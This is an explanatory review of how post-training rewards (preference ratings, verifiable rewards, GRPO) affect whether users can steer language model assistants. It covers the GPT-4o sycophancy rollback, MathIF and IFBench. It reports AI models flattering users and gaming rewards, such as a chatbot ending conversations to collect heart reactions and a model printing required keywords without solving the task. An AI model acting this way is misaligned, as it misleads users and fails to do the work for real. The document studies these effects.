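# Reward Signals for Steerability and User Control in Training Language Model Assistants

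## What steering an assistant means, and how assistants are trained

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes text in reply to what a user types. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. They then turn this text predictor into an assistant through further training, all of which is called post-training. Much of post-training uses rewards. A reward is a number assigned to an output, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that this number tends to go up. Most rewards in use are answer-quality rewards, which score a single answer for being good or correct, regardless of what happens later in the conversation.

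Steerability is how reliably a user can get a model to meet a particular goal by instructing and correcting it. It is different from answer quality, and it isn't obvious that rewarding answer quality should produce it, because a user steers over several messages and the reward usually comes after only one.

To see what steering involves, suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a polite letter to the landlord about a broken boiler, in under 200 words. The draft is 190 words long but dates the breakdown to March, and the tenant replies that it was February. The assistant should correct the month in the first line, update the number of weeks without heating, and leave the rest as it was. After reading the second draft, the tenant decides that the letter should ask for a rent reduction instead of complaining, and that it should sound firmer, but not as if a lawyer wrote it.

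The word limit requires compliance with an instruction, which anyone can check by counting. The date requires correction uptake, which means that the next output changes as a valid correction asked. Checking that requires comparing the two drafts. The firm but unlawyerly letter raises the question of reachability, which is whether the tenant can get, in a tolerable number of tries, to a result they could not have described at the start. This last case is common. As the blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* observes, people often find out what they want by seeing what they don't want. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of steerability on the difference between what a model can produce and what a user with a goal can get from it.

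An assistant can be good at the first of these and poor at the others. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an open post-training recipe from Amazon and reports scores after each stage. Partway through post-training, the model scored 90.5% on IFEval, which tests single requests with checkable constraints, and 31.1% on Multi-challenge, which tests instruction-following over several turns. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse the model was over several turns. Still, a developer who looked only at IFEval would have thought the model needed little more work on following instructions.

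### From text predictor to assistant

After the first phase of training, a model asked for the capital of France may just continue with more questions about capitals, because it has seen lists of questions in its training text. Nathan Lambert uses this example in the RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, to explain why post-training starts with imitation. In instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good replies and train it to predict the replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with about 13,000 prompts, for which hired contractors wrote the replies. After the further steps described below, the model became InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues later used nine million examples from public datasets, many of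 them written by other models, and commissioned no new human annotation.

Imitation gives the model one reply to copy. It carries no information about which of two replies is better, and preference ratings supply that. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the answers. They then trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r$, and its training fits the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a person would choose:

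$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred about 88% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers in place of the contractors, but it also reflects the limits of their judgments. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also had not written the prompts, so, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, they could misunderstand what a user meant.

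Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train the model. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The update is proportional to $A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $A$, the advantage, is how much better the answer scored than expected. A penalty usually discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

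The method only shifts probabilities, so it depends on what the model already does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. For example, rewarding clarifying questions has no effect if the model never asks one during training.

The more serious limit for steering is that each episode, meaning one complete run that earns a reward, ends too early. In the InstructGPT set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer. Lambert describes this arrangement as standard, with the next prompt drawn from a fixed dataset regardless of the model's answer. A user's reaction to the answer therefore cannot affect the reward. Even so, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the InstructGPT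 models followed explicit constraints more often. An answer-quality reward can therefore teach compliance, but its effect on uptake and reachability is much less clear.

Training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, so that the trained model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. Developers call this reward hacking. When a task has a definite right answer, they can avoid the problem with a verifiable reward, a score that a program or fixed rule computes. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing the reward model with a checking function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. A mathematical answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead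 to reward hacking in long training runs.

Programs can check whether a response follows some instructions, just as they can check arithmetic. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), each constraint in a request has its own checking function. The tenant's 200-word limit could be checked this way and used as a verifiable reward, although the request for "firmer, but not like a lawyer" could not.

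Many of these training runs use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek-R1 trained on 16 attempts per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from that question, so Chang and colleagues screen out such prompts.

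Imitation came first historically, followed by preferences and then verifiable rewards, but current developers rearrange these stages freely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams with production systems usually keep updating the ratings and reward models rather than running the preference pipeline once. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. One reason, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), is that a reward model would only have added noise, since every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning had a programmatic check. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds a stage between imitation and reinforcement learning in which a larger model grades the smaller one's output step by step. Chang and colleagues run eight stages and put preference ratings last, because they consider that reward the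 easiest to game and want to limit the model's exposure to it.

One of their eight stages comes close to training for correction. A language model plays a user who keeps adding instructions, revises earlier requirements and introduces distractions, while other models play the assistant. The model in training then writes the reply to the user's final message and is rewarded according to a list of criteria. The stage used 13,000 of these conversations, averaging about six turns each, along with a set of single requests. Training on both raised the Multi-challenge score from 31.1% to 55.8%.

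That large gain is evidence that single-reply rewards can help with later turns. But the reward covers only the last reply, and other models wrote the earlier ones. It can therefore teach a model to respect a revision, but not to write a first draft that is easy to revise or to ask the question that would have made the revision unnecessary.

### Two assistants and one correction

Suppose a user sends one correction after an assistant's first draft, and scores both drafts from 0 to 10 by how well they meet the user's goal. Assistant A scores 7 before the correction and 7 after it. Assistant B scores 6 and then 9, and Assistant C scores 3 and then 9.

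| Assistant | First answer | After the correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A developer would pick A over B by comparing first answers, but B over A by comparing final results. The same choice affects training. If GRPO put A's and B's first answers in one group and rewarded them by their own scores, the mean reward would be 6.5, and the update would make A's answer more probable and B's less so. With the final results as rewards, the mean would be 8, and the update would do the opposite.

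The harm from the first comparison depends on why B ends higher. B's first answer may have scored lower because it set out two options, or left a gap and asked about it, and this made the later 9 possible. If so, rewarding first answers works directly against steerability. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* argues that this happens in practice, because people who rate single replies never see the benefit of a clarifying question and so favor immediate solutions. The argument is plausible, but the post doesn't measure how raters behave. Alternatively, B may just be better at revising, for reasons unrelated to its first draft. In that case, rewarding first answers doesn't train this skill but doesn't suppress it either, and a developer could train revision separately.

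Rewarding the gain instead would be a mistake. C has the largest gain, but its final answer is only as good as B's, and its user has to read a much worse draft first. B could double its reward by lowering the quality of its first answer from 6 to 3 and changing nothing else. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more probable, so a model that sometimes wrote weak first drafts during training would learn to write more of them.

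Using the final score alone is a milder fault, but it gives B and C the same result. Some users leave without sending a correction and keep the first draft. If a share $p$ of users sends the correction, users end with an average score of 7 for A, $6 + 3p$ for B, and $3 + 6p$ for C. B beats A when more than a third of users correct the draft. C never beats B, and matches it only when every user sends the correction. These averages still leave out the time users spend writing the correction. A conversation-level reward tries to score the whole conversation by both the result the user ends up with and the time and effort it took to get there.

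### Sycophancy, activation steering and corrigibility

Steerability requires more than doing whatever the user last said, which would be easy to train but not worth having. An assistant that did so would be prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's real interest. Sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Suppose a user objects to a date in an answer and the assistant changes it. The same visible behavior is correction uptake if the user was right and sycophancy if the user was wrong.

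The two may also be hard to separate inside a model. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), researchers challenged models on their answers and measured how often they gave up right answers (caving) and wrong ones (correction). They then edited the internal state of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make it keep its answers. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but correction also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Applying the edit selectively, using a predictor of whether the first answer was right, raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the researchers supplied the truth about whether it was right. In that model, at least, reducing sycophancy also reduced uptake unless there was a way to tell good objections from bad ones. Training rewards face the same difficulty, because rewarding a model for changing its answer regardless of who is right will encourage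 caving, and rewarding it for keeping its answer will discourage correction.

Researchers also use "steering" for a separate subject, editing a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), for example, an edit of moderate strength switched a model's reasoning into Chinese in 98% of examples. Such edits require access to the network's internals, which a user typing messages doesn't have, so the user has to steer with words.

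Corrigibility involves higher stakes than steerability and concerns different people. A corrigible system does not resist correction or shutdown by those responsible for it, such as its developer or the company that runs it, and these need not include the user. An assistant that revises letters exactly as its users ask could still resist being retrained, and one that turns down many of its users' requests could still accept shutdown.

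The two kinds of control can conflict. Some of Chang and colleagues' training conversations open with a system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the assistant, and the model has to keep to those instructions when the user challenges them. On those points, Chang and colleagues deliberately train the assistant to be harder for its user to steer.

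## Preference ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A preference rating records which of two or more answers to the same request a person preferred. Developers turn these choices into scores using the formula given earlier for reward models, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If answer $A$ scores 1.1 points more than answer $B$, a rater should choose $A$ about 75% of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so if three in four raters chose $A$, the gap between the two scores ends up near 1.1.

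The probabilities depend only on the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of them. Ratings therefore rank an answer only against other answers to the same prompt. This is a sensible way to measure quality, but it doesn't directly measure steering, which consists of changing the prompt and getting a suitably different answer.

### What raters saw in 2022

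Each ranking by the InstructGPT contractors gave between 6 and 36 pairs of answers. The contractors also marked on a form, among other things, whether each answer had failed to follow the instruction and whether it had met a stated constraint. But Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings alone, so an ignored instruction affected the reward only if it led the contractors to rank the answer lower.

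A separate group of contractors, who produced none of the training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than those who did produce it. Because the contractors were rating answers to other people's prompts, they were told to infer the customer's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Skipping unclear prompts keeps noise out of the data, but it also removes the requests where a clarifying question would have been most useful.

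*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a different rating setup at Anthropic, in which crowdworkers held their own conversations with a model. At every turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The rater was also the user, so they knew what the request meant and could favor a reply that took up a correction they had made one message earlier.

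Anthropic's researchers and the workers chose the same reply only about 63% of the time, a lower rate of agreement than at OpenAI. The Bradley-Terry scores still summarized the workers' choices well. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by score gap and measured how often workers had chosen the higher-scoring reply. The rates for helpfulness ratings closely matched the formula's predictions.

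The user may not be the best rater. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert mentions a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether a different person should rate the answers to avoid sycophancy. The user knows best whether an answer served its purpose, but the answer may also flatter them. Lambert adds that separating the two roles makes it impractical to rate multi-turn conversations, because someone has to keep the conversation going in real time.

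### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Steerability depends on what the assistant would have done with a different request, but a rater sees only what it did with the one it received.

Suppose one assistant writes every complaint letter in the same firm tone, and another uses whatever tone the user asks for. 90% of users want a firm letter and 10% want a friendly one. The two assistants are equally good at firm letters, so raters split evenly on those requests, but they choose the adaptable assistant 90% of the time on the friendly requests. Its overall win rate is then $0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 54\%$. If the inflexible assistant's prose is slightly more polished, so that it wins 55% of the firm comparisons, the adaptable one's overall win rate drops to 49.5%, and a developer choosing by win rate would release the inflexible one.

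Training scores answers prompt by prompt, not by overall win rate, and a large dataset contains both firm and friendly requests. From enough of them, a reward model can learn that a friendly letter is good when the user asks for one and bad when the user asks for a firm one. This is presumably how InstructGPT got better at following explicit constraints. It works when the instruction is common in the data and a rater can quickly see whether the answer followed it. The reward model has much less to learn from when the user's goal is unusual, or when the user states it only after seeing a draft.

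Turn-by-turn rating also hides the later effects of a reply. Anthropic's workers chose between two replies before they knew where either would lead, and the conversation never continued from the one they rejected. The data therefore can't show how much effort a rejected clarifying question would have saved.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used the product each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

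OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave more detail. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

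Before the release, results looked good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

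In the second post, OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the metrics for its A/B tests. This matters more than OpenAI suggests, because the same kind of signal was also part of the training reward. The tests were meant to check whether training had gone well, but a model that had learned to get thumbs-up would be expected to pass them.

Afterwards OpenAI said that it would

- treat problems of behavior, including personality and deception, as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good,
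- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing,
- let volunteers try some models before release, and publish known limitations with each update.

OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities and a way to give feedback that would directly influence a conversation. It explained that no single default could suit 500 million people. Unlike the other remedies, such as better evaluations to help OpenAI choose a default, these features let users move away from that default.

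The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, puts more of the blame on a deliberate push for engagement. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation that it weighted signals badly, since a company seeking engagement would watch both approval ratings and usage patterns.

### Do raters reward agreement?

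OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports a training run without the thumbs signal. Other work gives some idea of how much the signal could have contributed.

A mild bias among raters can become a strong one in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealized version of training, in which the probability of each answer ends up proportional to

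$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a user states something false, the base model agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, which under Bradley-Terry is a score gap of about 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model agrees 41% of the time. With $\beta = 4$, it agrees 76% of the time, well above the raters' 62%. If the base model almost never endorses the false claim, training has little to amplify and the change stays small. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

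Whether real raters favor agreeable answers is less clear than the GPT-4o story suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three human preference datasets were. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data from 2022, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators across five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where agreement was right, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim.

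When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning that annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The result evidently depends a lot on who rates and under what instructions. Chatbot Arena users vote on whatever they like, so of the three groups they most resemble people clicking a thumbs-up button.

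The closest thing to a controlled experiment on such buttons comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji). They added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested the three resulting models with real users, on at least a million prompts each.

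| Weight on "Love" | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reactions are rare, so a 28% increase is a rise from about 1.0 to 1.28 per thousand messages. The rise in "bye" is reward hacking. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both models trained on the reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Many of these questions were routine offers of further help, so the drop doesn't show that the models asked fewer clarifying questions. But training on approval also made these offers rarer, and they invite the user to redirect the assistant.

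### Approval and control

A developer learns from a thumbs-up that the user liked an answer, but not whether the user had asked for what they liked or could have got something else. A person who shares a business plan to find its weak points may still enjoy being told that it is brilliant, and click the button. If they had written "be more critical" instead, their reply would at least have specified the change they wanted. The updated GPT-4o was very responsive to its users' moods and opinions, but less so to their goals.

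I would be wrong to infer from this that users could no longer steer the model.

OpenAI's stopgap was an instruction in the system prompt, so the company evidently expected the model to change its behavior when told to. OpenAI did not report in either post how well ordinary users' requests for blunter answers worked. The episode is good evidence that users' approval can rise while the model's default behavior gets worse for them, but only weak evidence about how their control over the model changed.

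### Reward models that know the user

One reply is that the ratings are fine and the reward model only lacks information about the user. With that information, it could score an answer by that person's preferences instead of an average rater's. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers might train models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tests whether reward models can use such information. It combines 18 sets of values, taken from real respondents to the World Values Survey (an international survey of beliefs), with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 users. The values vary along four dimensions (traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression), and so do the styles (length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth). For each of 24 prompts, GPT-4o wrote answers that leaned towards opposite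 values, then rewrote them in contrasting styles. Each user and prompt has six kinds of pairing for each of the four style dimensions, which gives $288 \times 24 \times 4 \times 6 = 165{,}888$ preference pairs. The reward model must pick the answer that the user would want.

Four general language models and two purpose-built reward models served as judges. The best judge's accuracy was about 42% without any information about the user and about 75% with the full profile, which contained around 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant facts, accuracy was above 99%.

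Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given the relevant facts, so that last figure shows that the pairs have a recognizable right answer and shouldn't be credited to the judges. The 25-point gap still shows that the judges could apply a preference when someone pointed it out, but often failed to find it among 200 others. A reward model with 75% accuracy would favor the wrong answer in one pair out of four.

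The judges also favored answers that matched the user's preferred style over answers that matched the user's values, by about 33 percentage points on average, when the prompt didn't say which mattered more. The bias persisted when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the length of the values section doesn't explain it. Training on such a judge would reward an assistant more for matching a user's style preferences than for respecting the user's values.

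*EVALUESTEER* has limits as a test of control. Its users are synthetic, its judges only choose between two finished answers, and it tests fixed profiles rather than requests made mid-conversation. The judges were also fairly small models from 2025 or earlier. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer judges can tell an answer that meets a particular user's criteria from one deliberately written to avoid them. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 75.94% in its best subject area.

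The similarity to the 75% in *EVALUESTEER* is a coincidence, since the judges in this comparison did not see the user's profile. They could do better than chance because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Human raters scored them 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. More discouragingly, adding raw profiles to standard reward models made them less accurate, and reward models built for personalization reached at most 67.6% accuracy. However, Ma and colleagues had only one query per user, which put some of these methods at a disadvantage because they expect several.

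Giving an assistant information about the user can also make it more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile includes both what a person wants done and what that person would like to hear, so a reward model conditioned on the user would need to separate the two.

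### Rating whole conversations

Another reply is to keep the raters and change what they compare. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers normally collect a preference only on the answer to the final prompt of a conversation. Adding earlier messages as context doesn't help much by itself. *AIR* (2025) compared preference data with single-turn and multi-turn contexts. The multi-turn data raised scores by only 0.7 on the second turn of MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and did not raise them on single-turn benchmarks. *AIR* notes that benchmarks that demand little of later turns may hide some of the benefit. However, the preferences in that experiment were still between single answers.

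*MUSIC* (2025) identifies this focus on the final turn as a reason reward models judge whole conversations poorly. It addresses this by generating pairs of conversations that differ in quality over several turns, without human raters, who would be prohibitively expensive for conversations of this length. *InterMT* (2025), which deals with conversations that mix text and images, sets out two ways to use human preferences. A reward model can learn which reply people prefer at a given point, or which of two complete conversations they prefer when both began with the same question.

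When raters compare complete conversations, they can see where each first reply led, which fixes one of the two omissions described above. The other remains because each conversation still follows one user with one goal. Someone has to start again and ask for something else to find out whether the assistant could have served a different goal from the same starting point. Doing that with people at the scale of a training run is expensive, which is one reason developers have turned to simulated users.

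## Verifiable rewards and the loss of instruction-following in reasoning models

Verifiable rewards avoid the sycophancy that comes from training on users' approval, because a program checks the final answer and whether the user likes the response doesn't affect the score. But these rewards carry very little information about what the user asked for. Suppose a student wants a math problem solved in under 100 words and without calculus, because the class hasn't covered it. A checker that compares the final number with the known result gives a reward of 1 to any solution with the right answer, even if it runs to 600 words and uses calculus.

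A reward that treats correct answers equally, whether or not they keep to a student's word limit, can still train a model to break the limit if attempts that keep to it are wrong more often. For example, a model trained with GRPO might make 16 attempts at a problem, in which two of the six that keep to the limit are right and eight of the ten that break it are right. The mean reward is 0.625, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The advantage averages −0.60 over the attempts that kept to the limit and +0.36 over those that broke it. The update therefore makes breaking the limit more likely, although the reward does not depend on length. If attempts of both kinds were right equally often, both averages would be zero.

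Most math problems used in training don't come with such constraints. They give the model a lot of practice at reasoning to an answer, but none at following a user's instructions while doing so. Whether that practice makes it worse at following instructions is an empirical question.

### The MathIF benchmark

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called MathIF. Its 420 prompts are built from problems ranging from primary-school word problems (the GSM8K dataset) to competition questions (AIME). A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The 15 constraints concern length, wording, format, and how the response must begin or end. For example, a prompt may forbid commas or require exactly three bullet points. A short program checks each constraint, and a separate check compares the final answer with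 the correct one.

The main measure, hard accuracy, is the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint, so a response that meets two of three constraints counts as a failure. "Compliance" below refers to hard accuracy.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 open reasoning models, and the best of them, Qwen3-14B, complied with the constraints on 50.7% of prompts. Model size predicted compliance poorly. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reached 41.4%, slightly less than Qwen3-4B at 44.1%. Problem difficulty mattered more, with Qwen3-32B complying on 73% of the GSM8K prompts but only 18% of the AIME prompts. Adding constraints also made 21 of the 23 models solve fewer problems, and Qwen3-14B dropped from 71.4% to 64.3%.

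Separate averages for correctness and compliance don't show how often a response is both. Qwen3-32B was correct on 70.0% of the constrained prompts and compliant on 43.8%, so it could have been both on anywhere from 13.8% to 43.8% of them. In the four models that Fu and colleagues broke down this way, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only one of the two. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same joint standard to training and examines whether optimizing against a checker preserves the combination of correctness and compliance that users need.

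### Before and after training

To test whether training for reasoning caused the low scores, Fu and colleagues trained four small models themselves, using a set of about 40,000 math problems. In the imitation runs, the models learned from long solutions by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. The researchers kept only the roughly 18,000 solutions that were correct and not too long. In the reinforcement learning runs, they used GRPO and rewarded the models for correct answers. One variant added a bonus of 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the final answer.

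Each cell gives compliance on MathIF, then average correctness on five math benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 1.2 | 16.0 / 13.6 | 9.3 / 18.9 | 9.8 / 20.7 |
| Imitation | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 8.1 / 29.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 7.9 / 12.5 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.6 / 40.7 |
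| Reinforcement only | 9.5 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.9 / 32.6 |
| Reinforcement with format bonus | 11.0 / 11.2 | 14.5 / 24.8 | 7.6 / 24.0 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

Correctness rose and compliance fell in every run, with one exception for each. Most of the drops in compliance were small. For three of the four models, compliance never fell by more than nine of the 420 prompts (about two percentage points), a difference that chance could easily produce in a single run. These models also had little compliance to lose, because they failed to comply with about nine in ten constrained prompts before training.

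The general-purpose 7B model gives much better evidence. It complied on 67 prompts before training, 44 after reinforcement learning alone, 33 after imitating long solutions, and 32 after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. So rewarding correct answers can reduce compliance by itself, but in this experiment imitation reduced it more.

The released models that Fu and colleagues compared show a similar loss. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4% on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable constraints, while a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 78.7%. Two 32-billion-parameter models fell from about 80% to below 60% after similar training. None of these three retrained models went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so part of the loss seems to come from the long style of reasoning that verifiable rewards encourage and other models then copy, rather than directly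 from the rewards.

### Longer reasoning

Fu and colleagues sorted three models' responses by reasoning length and found that those with the longest reasoning had the lowest compliance. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning reduces compliance, because hard problems lead to long reasoning and might reduce compliance for other reasons.

They also lengthened the reasoning directly by appending the word "Wait" whenever a small model tried to stop. On the GSM8K prompts, the share of constraints the model met declined steadily as the number of extensions rose from two to eight. The problems were the same throughout, so their difficulty can't explain the decline.

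In another experiment they continued the small model's training with different caps on response length. Responses over the cap earned nothing.

| Cap on response length (tokens) | Compliance | Math correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 | 14.3% | 39.8% |

A developer who picked the cap by math score would choose 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and wouldn't see the resulting loss in compliance. The trend isn't perfectly smooth, and the highest and lowest compliance scores differ by 20 prompts out of 420.

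One explanation is that the model loses track of the constraint because a long chain of reasoning separates the request from the answer. To test this, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Compliance in Qwen3-32B rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently meet many of the constraints it had been breaking. An ordinary user can't insert a reminder at that point but could send one after reading the answer, though this takes another turn.

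### Rewarding the constraints themselves

Programs can also check constraints such as word limits, so a developer can reward a model for meeting them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, by Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, studies how well this works.

Pyatkin and colleagues first asked whether models that do well on IFEval have learned to follow constraints in general. IFEval uses 25 constraint templates, and by 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on it. The new benchmark, IFBench, applies 58 constraints not in IFEval to 300 requests from real users. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Some of that gap exists because the new constraints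 are harder, but Pyatkin and colleagues attribute much of it to overfitting, since developers had trained their models on IFEval's templates.

The researchers then wrote 29 more constraints for training and combined them with the IFEval constraints, putting up to six in a single request. They rewarded the model with a weighted sum over the constraints it met. Training an earlier version of Tülu 3 this way raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. None of IFBench's 58 test constraints appeared in training, so this gain shows that the model improved on unfamiliar requests, though it still failed more than half of them.

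Some of the learning was narrow even within a template. When training used sentence limits between 20 and 40 and the test used limits between 1 and 20, the model did worse than when the ranges overlapped. Training on a wider range fixed this.

The programs that check constraints can also sort answers into pairs, with one answer that meets every constraint and one that doesn't. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. With the same starting model and prompts, DPO reached 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO reached 89.7%. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, DPO reached 29.3% and GRPO reached 30.6%, so GRPO's advantage nearly disappeared.

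The training had a drawback that mirrors the one in MathIF. A reward for satisfying constraints alone gives no credit for doing the task. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required certain keywords, some highlighting and at least 972 words. The trained model printed the keywords over and over in bold and never solved the problem. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges overall quality, also fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

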